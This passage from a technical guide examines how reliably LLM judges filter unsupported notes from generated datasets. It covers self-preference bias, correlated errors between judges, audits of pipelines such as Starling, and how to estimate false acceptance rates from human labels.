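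Invented citations have the lowest median, but Llama's 24% makes them look harder to catch than they were for the other judges. Without Llama, the judges averaged about 83% on invented citations and 84% on unaddressed arguments. A program can catch many invented citations without a judge by searching the source for every case name in the note. The same search works for people, drugs and places if it allows for abbreviations and other spellings.

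A text search can't catch a swap between the majority and the dissent, because the holding and the judges' names both appear in the decision. The model judging the note has to keep track of who is speaking. Gemini 3 Flash labelled 86% of these claims correctly, its worst result on any distortion, while GLM-4.7 labelled 98% correctly. Similar mistakes are possible wherever a document describes views its author doesn't hold, such as a rival theory in a scientific paper. If a program cuts such a document into passages, each passage should keep the heading that identifies the speaker, because without it neither the model that writes the note nor the one that judges it can get the attribution right.

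### Outside knowledge in place of the source

Among the 27 hardest claims, Demir and Canbaz found several that judges seemed to accept because of legal knowledge from outside the source. One decision records only that the defendant violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The claim describes the case as an appeal from a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". That description of the offence is accurate but does not appear in the decision, yet the judges often labelled the claim "supported".

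Ding and colleagues would call this claim out-dependent, since it follows from the decision only with outside knowledge. A pipeline that allows such knowledge would keep the claim, so part of the 15.4% depends on whether outside knowledge counts as support. But a judge that uses its own knowledge to fill gaps can also accept a claim that only sounds right.

Models can judge many claims without reading a source. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) had five open models label claims as supported or refuted, first from the claim alone and then with the evidence. On claims about climate change, Llama 3.1 70B was 83% accurate without the evidence and 84% with it. On FEVEROUS, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, the evidence raised its accuracy from 62% to 82%. A high score on familiar facts is therefore weak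 evidence that a judge uses the source.

Memory helps much less with claims about particular documents. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, the collection of human-labelled claims mentioned in earlier sections. Balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The weakest judge with the source scored 18.8 percentage points higher than the strongest without it, although their prices differed at least tenfold.

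Outside knowledge can also make a judge reject supported claims. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), two judges assessed streams of claims, some of which were legitimate updates to facts the models already believed. Although the prompt said that any source supplied was correct, one judge accepted 30% of the sourced updates, compared with 99% of the sourced facts that were new. The other accepted 40% of the sourced updates and 65% of the sourced new facts.

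*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found a similar problem in judges that grade answers against a reference answer. They became less accurate when the reference contradicted their beliefs, but lost almost no accuracy when an altered reference agreed with those beliefs. A support filter that uses such a judge could discard notes that report surprising findings or recent changes.

A builder can test for both mistakes by altering the source. For example, they could change the height in the Eiffel Tower passage from 300 metres to 200. A judge that follows the passage should then accept a note that gives 200 and reject one that gives 300, while a judge that relies on memory may do the reverse. The altered passages should be used only in the test set so that false statements do not end up in the finished dataset.

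### Longer sources

Hobbs and Hinson found lower accuracy on longer sources, but their long and short sources came from different datasets. Bernardelle and colleagues separated length from subject matter by keeping the evidence the same and padding the prompt with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas.

When the evidence came first in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on FEVEROUS stayed between 83% and 84% at every prompt length up to 16,384 tokens. When the evidence came 70% of the way through, accuracy fell from 83% at 2,048 tokens to 64% at 8,192. Qwen3-32B's accuracy stayed between 77% and 82% with the evidence at that position. Accuracy combines false acceptances and false rejections, so these results do not show the effect on false acceptances alone.

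Kumar and colleagues found that judges caught 2 to 5 percentage points fewer of the errors people had marked when the source was mixed in with ten irrelevant documents. Giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the detections, so a well-chosen extract can do nearly as well as the whole document. A plausible but wrong document, however, raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

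*LongNovel* (2026) tests much longer sources. Its judges read stretches of Chinese and English novels, 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long, and scored a summary of each from 0 to 5, with 3 or more counting as acceptance. In half the summaries, a model had either made mistakes while summarising or inserted errors on purpose. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Judge | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
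|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% |

Some judges did worse at longer lengths, and others did not. The published scores imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted about a quarter of the faulty summaries at 16,000 tokens and about a third at 100,000. DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted about 17% at 100,000. Claude's decline could be partly due to chance, because the test has only 100 summaries at each of the two longest lengths, and the 95% interval for Claude's balanced accuracy at 100,000 tokens runs from 58% to 76%.

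Splitting the task into smaller checks did not reliably help. One method in *LongNovel* cut each summary into short pieces, compared each piece with a matching stretch of the novel, and accepted the summary only if every piece passed. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy rose from 74% to 75%, while the older DeepSeek-V3's fell from 67% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. A weaker judge makes more mistakes on each piece, and these add up when every piece must pass.

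*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) also tested detectors on long sources, using human labels. An ordinary prompted judge was competitive with more specialised methods, but all fell well short of the best possible score.

### Audits of working pipelines

*Self Driving Datasets* (Jones, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest audit of a judge used as a working filter rather than tested on a benchmark. It presents Starling, a system that extracts biomedical records from 22.5 million papers. Gemma 4 31B writes the records, each with a supporting passage. A small judge, Qwen3.5-9B, then checks five things: whether the record fits the task, whether its main value is right, whether the passage is faithful to the paper, whether the other details are accurate, and whether the record names the right molecule or gene. The filter keeps only records that pass all five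 checks, and about 6.3 million did.

Jones and colleagues had two stronger models check at least 3,000 of the kept records for each of six tasks.

| Task | Kept records that Opus 4.7 rejected | Kept records that GPT-5.4 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Oral bioavailability | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Links between genes and diseases | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| Location of proteins in the cell | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Lethal dose | 3.9% | 5.7% |
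| Passage from blood to brain | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| Chemical reactions | 4.7% | 7.8% |

These are estimates of contamination, and we can't calculate false acceptance rates from them without knowing how many records were bad before filtering. Suppose that 5% of the records left after filtering are bad and that the judge keeps 95% of good records. If 20% of the raw records were bad, the judge accepts 20% of the bad ones. If only 6% were bad, it accepts 78% of them. The five checks also cover more than support, so a record that is faithful to its paper can still count as bad if it is irrelevant to the task.

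The auditors make mistakes too. For links between genes and diseases, GPT-5.4 rejected more than six times as many records as Opus 4.7, so at least one of their rejection rates was far from the true error rate. GPT-5 wrongly rejected 6% of supported sentences in the VeriGray test. If GPT-5.4 made this mistake equally often, it would reject about 6% of a perfect dataset, which is close to the share it rejected on most tasks.

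*Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) gives an example of such false rejections, using claims generated from statistical tables. For 16% of the claims, at least one of two judges did not label the claim true. In a sample of 100 claims, the usual causes were how the prompt presented the data and, for one judge, harmless rounding. An auditor can also wrongly accept a note by overlooking the same missing details as the judge, so the rejection rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on contamination.

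Human checks of Starling gave similar figures on a much smaller scale. Six annotators each reviewed 25 records for two of the tasks, and they passed 97.3% of the blood-to-brain records and 94.0% of the lethal-dose records. Another check compared Starling with four hand-curated databases, using molecules for which Starling had at least three records. When most of Starling's records for a molecule disagreed with the database, annotators read the papers. They found Starling wrong for at most 1.8% of the molecules compared and the databases wrong for 5.5% to 19.7%. The true rates could be higher, because nobody checked the molecules on which Starling and the database agreed. The comparison also does not measure the error rate of single records, because the majority can be right when one record is wrong.

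*Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) describes a smaller audit in which people read both accepted and rejected records. The records came from a pipeline that extracts data on breaking down PET plastic. A model judge checked each record against the source article, and a rule-based grader compared it with reference data. Reviewers read all 51 records on which the two disagreed, all 12 that both flagged, and a random sample of 49 that both accepted.

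All 49 accepted records were correct, so the error rate among such records is below about 6% with 95% confidence. The reviewers agreed with the judge on 96 of the 112 records, or 86%. The sample contains every disputed record but only some of the undisputed ones, so this figure is not the judge's accuracy on the whole dataset. All 16 of the judge's mistakes were among the 63 records that at least one grader had flagged.

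### Planted errors and natural ones

PARCEL uses planted errors rather than natural ones, which a model makes while trying to write a correct note. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, survey tests of both kinds and warn that performance on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. The procedure for planting errors can leave out common mistakes or give the inserted text a recognisable style.

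The results so far are broadly consistent with natural errors being harder to catch, with one clear exception.

| Texts | Errors | Judge | Unsupported texts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about court decisions (PARCEL) | Planted | Seven models | 3.5% to 19.2% |
| Summary sentences (VeriGray) | Natural | GPT-5 | 29% |
| Summary sentences (VeriGray) | Natural | DeepSeek-V3 | 79% |
| Novel summaries, 100,000-token sources | Both | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 33% |
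| GPT-4o's answers to legal questions | Natural | A model judge with the official answers | 3.2% |

The last row comes from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where the judge graded answers to questions about statutes. The judge accepted very few wrong answers but rejected 15% of the right ones, often because they were less specific than the official answer. Comparing two answers to the same question is easier than searching a document for support, so this result is a poor guide to how well a judge would filter out unsupported notes. The other rows differ in their texts and judges as well as in whether the errors were planted or natural, and no test here gives the same judge both kinds of error in the same documents.

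Natural errors include kinds that a person planting errors might not think of. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that was asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. It replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give enough information, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge found no error in this cautious answer in three separate runs without the passages, but detected the mistake when it was given them.

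Training results also suggest that planted errors have distinctive features. In *LongNovel*, training Qwen3-32B on summaries with natural errors raised its balanced accuracy at 16,000 tokens only from 59.0% to 60.5%. Adding summaries with planted errors raised it to 77.5%. The larger training set may explain some of the gain, but the test also contained errors planted by the same procedure, so the model may have learned to recognise the errors that procedure produces.

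Some evidence suggests that training on planted errors can transfer to real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to detect errors that the same model had inserted into reviews of scientific papers. The trained detector found all 20 genuine errors in 1,161 real reviews, but with so few errors, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. Its false-alarm rate was 22.1%, or roughly 250 reviews, so more than nine in ten of its alarms were false.

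Natural errors from the pipeline itself are the better guide to a judge's false acceptance rate because they come in the right kinds and proportions, but they are harder to label. In *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians checked model-written claims against patient records and agreed on only 34.0% of the claims that at least one of them called unsupported. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six judges had consistency scores with radiologists of only 0.37 to 0.55 on natural errors. The judges missed real errors and reported errors that did not exist.

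To measure how often a judge accepts unsupported notes, people need to label a random sample of notes taken before the judge filters any out. If 20% of notes are unsupported, a sample of 500 contains about 100 unsupported ones. If the judge accepts 20 of these, its false acceptance rate is probably between 13% and 29%. If only 1% of notes are unsupported, finding 100 of them would take about 10,000 labels, so planting errors in notes is the only practical way to test the judge on many examples.

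The planted errors should then imitate the mistakes people found in the sample. For example, *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection* inserts into legal briefs the kinds of citation errors that have appeared in real court filings. A builder can measure the false acceptance rate for each kind of error and weight it by how often that kind occurs in the pipeline. The result still depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones, so the builder should also run the judge on the few real errors in the sample.

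## Whether the model that wrote the note should judge it

Self-filtering needs only one model and is CuratorKIT's default. However, the model may approve its own mistakes, for three possible reasons. The examples in the table use the Eiffel Tower passage, which says that the tower stood 300 metres high and had a 20-year permit.

| Reason | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge favours text that reads like its own | It overlooks a height of 200 metres in a note written in its own style | Compare its scores for its own notes and for equally good notes by other models |
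| It repeats the misreading behind the error | The note says that building took 20 years, and the judge misreads the permit the same way | Count how often it accepts its own unsupported notes when other judges reject them |
| It shares the belief behind the error | The note adds the Champ de Mars, and the judge also associates the tower with it | Have it judge claims without the passage, or with a fact in the passage changed |

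Using a different model as the judge avoids the first problem, known as self-preference, unless the two models write alike. It avoids the second only if the judge reads the sentence differently, and the third only if the judge doesn't share the belief. Most research concerns self-preference.

### When a higher score is not bias

A model that writes better than its rivals should give its own work higher scores. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between answers by Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time, and a panel of three other models preferred Qwen's 54.5% of the time. If the panel was right, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though it chose them more often than Llama did. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74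 of 100 comparisons.

Leniency can also look like self-preference. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), GPT models overrated summaries of computer code whether machines or people had written them. To separate leniency from self-preference, a builder needs at least two writers and two judges. These invented figures are false acceptance rates:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
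|---|---|---|
| Unsupported notes by model A | 30% | 25% |
| Unsupported notes by model B | 20% | 15% |

Both judges accept more of model A's bad notes than of model B's, so A's errors are harder to spot. Judge A also accepts bad notes from both models at a rate 5 percentage points higher than judge B does. Neither difference is self-preference. If judge B accepted only 15% of A's bad notes, the gap between the judges on those notes would be 10 points larger than judge A's general leniency explains. Self-preference could account for those 10 points, but so could model A misreading the source the same way when it writes and when it judges.

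*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a related method for medical answers. It compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give the same answer. Using ranks removes the effect of leniency, because even a judge that scores every answer highly has to put them in order.

### Recognition or predictability

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues tested models on news summaries. They reported that models could recognise their own summaries and favoured them, and that the two were correlated, suggesting that a judge might reward a text because it recognises its own writing. But the study did not compare the models' preferences with human ones, so some of the favoured summaries may have been better.

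Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added that comparison, using conversations in which people had chosen between two chatbots' replies. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other reply, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight models. But people preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of these pairs, and an outside judge would show a similar gap if it missed the occasional flaw in GPT-4's generally strong replies.

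Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, first published in 2024, is that models prefer predictable text in general. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so this preference would look like self-preference even if the model didn't recognise its own work. Wataoka and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. Most of the six open models they tested preferred the more predictable reply, often more strongly than people did. For most of them, the preference was about as strong when neither reply was their own. Wataoka and colleagues could not test this on GPT-4 because its perplexity values were unavailable.

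If this explanation is right, a different judge helps only when the writer's text is less predictable to it. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) suggests that models may be too similar for this to happen. In over 94,000 judgments, nearly all the judges tended to prefer summaries written by models, including other models, to those written by people. The preference was stronger when the two summaries being compared shared fewer words.

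### A control for weak judges

A judge can also choose its own bad answer because it can't tell which answer is better. If a small model's answers are better in 5% of comparisons but it judges by guessing, it will choose them 50% of the time, which looks like a 45-point bias. This could explain part of a result from Chen and colleagues, in which the smallest Qwen2.5 model overrated itself by 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version by only 2.1.

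Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by swapping the writer. They take a question that the judge answered badly and measure the probability that it votes for its own answer over a better one. They then replace its answer with another model's bad answer to the same question:

self-preference = P(vote for own bad answer) − P(vote for another model's bad answer)

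On exam questions that Llama 3.1 70B had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer an average probability of 46.8%. When another model's wrong answer was substituted, the probability was 39.5%, so only the 7.3-point difference counts as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. The remaining self-preference was most consistent in the Qwen2.5 models, especially the larger ones.

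Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, which are the closest of these tests to note-writing. The middle column below is calculated from their results.

| Judge and news source | Vote for own worse summary | Vote for another model's worse summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 |
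| GPT-4, XSum | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |
| GPT-3.5, XSum | 50.0% | 69.8% | −19.8 |

Here the judges favoured other models' bad summaries over their own. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the replacement summaries came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. GPT-5 had judged both the replacements and the judges' own summaries worse than the alternative, but the replacements may still have been better than the judges' own. Each row also uses only 59 to 173 examples.

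Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found larger effects with a different control. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions, and Yang and colleagues paired answers with nearly equal scores. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three showed almost no bias. These figures depend on the two scoring models, which may undervalue qualities that other judges reasonably prefer.

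Roytburg and colleagues measured the 10.4% by changing the writer while keeping the same judge. A builder would change the judge instead, so the figure doesn't show what share of self-filtering mistakes a new judge would fix. For example, a model that accepts a bad note because it can't follow the passage shows no self-preference, but a more capable judge might still reject the note.

### Scoring one note against its source

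In most of these experiments, a judge chooses between two texts, while a support filter scores one note at a time. Suppose a judge gives its own unsupported note a 0.30 probability of being supported and another model's unsupported note 0.25. If it has to choose between them, it picks its own, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 rejects both. A small bias can therefore decide many close comparisons but change few filtering decisions.

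*Play Favorites* is closer to filtering because its nine judges scored one answer at a time. People rated the same 5,364 answers, and the study estimated self-preference with a regression. Leaving out an adjustment for each quality and the error term, it is

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ × (own answer) + λ × (answer from the same model family)

The last two terms apply only when the description in brackets is true. γ is the extra score a judge gives its own answer compared with an equally good one from an unrelated model. γ was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own families, so switching to another model from the same company may leave some of the bias.

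For faithfulness, most judges showed little or no self-preference. Mistral Large favoured its own answers more on faithfulness than on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down heavily. Most models showed less self-preference on summaries than on open-ended questions. The human ratings are an imperfect standard. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28 across all the qualities.

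The overall self-preference of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. Even a preference this small could lead a filter that passes only "all" to accept some notes that deserved "most". If the five faithfulness verdicts, from "none" to "all", are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, moving 8% of notes up one step would raise the average by 0.02.

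Min and colleagues also found bias in both directions on MSumBench, the collection of summaries described earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than other judges did, and Llama 3.1 70B scored its own lower. The comparison left out each judge's scores for other models' summaries, so a judge that was generous or harsh to every model would give the same result.

The same uncertainty affects a small test in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), where GPT-5.1 gave its own answers an average faithfulness score of 0.879 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 0.860. The test had 80 samples and no human labels, so GPT-5.1 may just have been a more lenient judge. But even small biases can matter when scores are used to rank writers. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models scored one another's summaries and human-written ones. Including the models' scores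 for their own summaries reversed some rankings between human and model summaries.

### Reducing self-preference

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by having judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these was chosen. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the other three must have averaged less than 20%. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not reliably help, and Roytburg and colleagues also found mixed results. A support filter could instead check each claim separately, but no one in these studies tested whether that reduces self-preference.

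Chen and colleagues reduced Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. But rewriting a note before checking it is risky, because the rewrite could remove an unsupported detail that is still in the original. Chen and colleagues also reduced the bias by training two different models on the same data. This could make a filter worse if it also taught the judge to make the writer's mistakes.

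*Play Favorites* suggests using human ratings to estimate a judge's self-preference, then subtracting it from the scores. This makes comparisons between writers fairer. But if one model wrote every note, subtracting 0.02 from every score has the same effect as raising the threshold by 0.02. It doesn't help catch an unsupported note that scores 0.95 because the judge repeated the writer's misreading.

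### Adding a second judge

A second judge can catch some of the unsupported notes that the first accepts. In the running example, each judge accepts 20% of unsupported notes and 95% of supported ones, and a note has to pass both. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of unsupported notes and 0.95 × 0.95 = about 90% of supported ones. But if the second judge accepts 60% of the unsupported notes that the first accepted, both accept 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% of unsupported notes.

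With 2,000 unsupported notes, that is the difference between keeping 80 and keeping 240. If false rejections are still independent, the two judges keep 7,220 of the 8,000 supported notes. In the earlier table, a single judge did about as well when its threshold was raised from 0.7 to 0.8, keeping 220 unsupported notes and 7,040 supported ones. With that much overlap, a second judge may not be worth adding.

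Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap on a task close to support checking. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one chosen most often by 100 people. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For two judges with the same error rate a and an error correlation of φ,

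chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong = a + φ × (1 − a)

At the average error rate of 32%, this gives 59%, compared with 32% if the errors were independent. The next table applies Kohli's correlations to the running example, where a is the 20% false acceptance rate. Kohli measured the correlations on errors of all kinds, and the table assumes that they also hold for false acceptances. It also assumes that false rejections are independent.

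| Error correlation | First judge's false acceptances that the second also accepts | Unsupported notes that pass both | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 20% | 4.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.16 (Kohli's least similar pair) | 33% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.39 (Kohli's average) | 51% | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.50 (the 60% case above) | 60% | 12.0% | 3.2% |
| 0.60 (Kohli's most similar pair) | 68% | 13.6% | 3.6% |

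With one judge, contamination is 5%. A second judge with Kohli's average correlation would remove nearly half of the unsupported notes that the first accepted, compared with 80% if the two judges were independent.

Choosing a model from another company does not guarantee a low correlation. The correlation averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families and about 0.44 for pairs from the same family. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most alike. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46.

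Kohli's sentence pairs were harder to classify than many notes, because two thirds of them had medium or high disagreement among the human annotators. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the overlap, because Kohli's results still imply a correlation of about 0.30 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, but in PARCEL, at least six of the seven judges were wrong on only 27 of 3,396 claims about court decisions.

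Models also make the same mistakes on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Unlike the 60% in the example above, this figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of less accurate models, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. The questions came without source documents, so these results are most relevant to shared beliefs.

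Adding more judges also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two versions of a Qwen judge that differed only in the random seed used for training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Some pairs of models may share far fewer errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested four pairs on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 2% to 47% of the time, depending on the pair. Part of that range may reflect how often each model was wrong.

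None of these studies measures how often a second judge catches the errors that a writing model misses in its own notes. A builder can measure this by giving the same human-labelled notes to the writing model and to several other possible judges. If one of the others accepts fewer unsupported notes without rejecting many more supported ones, it can replace the writing model as judge without adding any calls. A newer model isn't always the better choice. In one experiment, Llama-2 selected its own summaries better than Llama-3 did.

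If no single judge is accurate enough, the builder can use the same labels to measure how many more errors a second judge would catch. Suppose the first judge accepts 20 of 100 unsupported notes and the second rejects 8 of those 20. The second judge catches 40% of the first one's false acceptances in this sample, but the 95% interval runs from 19% to 64%. The builder can narrow that interval by labeling more of the notes that the first judge accepts.

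## Checking the judge against human raters

To learn a judge's error rates in a particular pipeline, the builder has to compare its verdicts with human labels. The measured rates depend on which notes the raters read, what they know about the judge's verdicts, and how accurate their own labels are.

### Which notes to label

Suppose people read 300 notes chosen at random from those the filter kept and find 15 unsupported. The estimated contamination is then 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. If the filter kept 8,000 notes, that interval corresponds to roughly 240 to 650 unsupported notes.

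Like the audit of Starling's kept records, this sample can't give the false acceptance rate, because it contains none of the unsupported notes that the judge rejected. The builder also needs a random sample of rejected notes. In the running example, the judge rejected 2,000 notes, and people read 200 of them and found 160 unsupported. The builder then scales up the count of unsupported notes in each sample to the group it came from.

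| Group | Notes read | Unsupported among them | Notes in the group | Estimated unsupported | Estimated supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 300 | 15 | 8,000 | 400 | 7,600 |
| Rejected | 200 | 160 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |

The estimated false acceptance rate is 400 ÷ 2,000 = 20%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 29%. The false rejection rate is 400 ÷ 8,000 = 5% (about 4% to 6.5%), and kappa is 0.75 (about 0.68 to 0.82).

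Adding up the raw counts without scaling them understates the false acceptance rate, because people read one in ten of the rejected notes but only about one in 27 of the kept ones. The 500 labelled notes include 175 unsupported ones, of which the judge accepted 15. Those raw counts give a rate of 8.6%, which is less than half the correct figure.

Nearly all the uncertainty in the false acceptance rate comes from the 15 unsupported notes in the kept sample, so reading more kept notes narrows the interval most. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) show how much the way labels are divided among groups can affect an estimate. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions by the model's stated confidence and estimated its overall accuracy from 200 labels. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels,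 and 2.5 when labels were assigned in proportion to group size. The stated confidence didn't have to be accurate, because it was only used to sort the answers into groups. A builder could group notes by the judge's score in the same way.

Notes have to be chosen at random within each group. A sample of mostly difficult notes reveals mistakes quickly but gives a misleading estimate of how often they occur. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) tested a program that flags unsupported claims in chatbot replies about invented films, cities and scientists. In a sample weighted towards difficult replies, 68% of its flags were right, compared with 87% in a balanced sample. Another language model supplied the reference labels, so these figures don't measure agreement with people. The open-source tool in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026)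 draws a random sample for labelling and checks whether the labelled items look representative.

The choice of confidence interval matters when errors are rare. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists three standard intervals for a judge's error rates: Wald, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson. If human raters find no unsupported notes among 300, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though a sample of 300 can't rule out a rate above zero. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.3%.

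### Labelling without the judge's verdict

At least two people should label each note using the written support rule, without seeing the judge's verdict, score or explanation. They should see kept and rejected notes mixed together, so that they can't guess the verdict from the group a note came from.

In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), people and GPT-4o rated whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI-written answer. People agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs when they worked from scratch, and on 72% of 4,165 pairs when they saw GPT-4o's label first. The two sets covered different questions, so seeing the label may not explain the whole difference. Still, a builder who shows raters the judge's labels first will probably overestimate how well the judge agrees with them.

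One reader isn't enough, because even a few wrong labels distort the false acceptance rate. Suppose a perfect judge accepts all 8,000 supported notes and rejects all 2,000 unsupported ones, and a reader mislabels 5% of each group. The reader correctly labels 1,900 notes as unsupported and wrongly labels another 400 as unsupported. The judge accepted those 400, so its false acceptance rate appears to be 400 out of 2,300, or 17%, instead of zero.

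Suppose a second reader also mislabels 5% of notes, independently of the first. The two then disagree on 9.5% of the notes and are both wrong on 0.25%. They can settle disagreements by rereading the passage together or asking a third person to decide, again without seeing the judge's verdict. If they settle every disagreement correctly, the perfect judge appears to accept only about 1% of unsupported notes.

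The builder should keep the original labels and report the kappa between the two readers to put the judge's kappa in context. A kappa of 0.6 between the judge and the readers is poor if the readers reach 0.9 with each other. If the readers also reach only 0.6, the support rule may be too vague to apply consistently, and it needs more decisions about common cases.

Human raters can agree very little about support. Thakur and colleagues had an independent person relabel 537 of their pairs to examine disagreements between GPT-4o and people. This person's kappa was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the original human raters, and Thakur and colleagues conclude that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. But 0.27 is also low. If the sample consisted mostly of disagreements, the new rater could not match both GPT-4o and the original raters on most pairs. The result is better evidence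 that the original human labels were unreliable than that GPT-4o's were good.

### Human labels that overlook small errors

Two people can also agree because they make the same mistake. Earlier sections described cases from *Averaging Bias* in which raters passed a sentence with one bad claim among good ones. In their main study, Zhang and colleagues examined whether the same happens with whole summaries. A summary should count as faithful only if every sentence is faithful, but they suspected that raters accept it when most sentences are.

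The study used four benchmarks that give each summary a single label. Five open models (three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) judged every sentence separately. Zhang and colleagues then combined the sentence verdicts in two ways. The strict rule gave a summary 1 if every sentence passed and 0 otherwise. The other rule averaged the verdicts, so a summary with two passing sentences out of three scored 0.67. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the benchmark's label when Qwen3-32B was the judge. It also shows for how many of the five judges the average correlated better.

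| Benchmark | Summaries | Strict rule | Average | Judges for which the average did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 |

A small difference between the two correlations does not rule out problems with the labels. In a simulation of DiverSumm with a perfect judge, the correlations were equal even though 40% of the labels followed the lenient rule.

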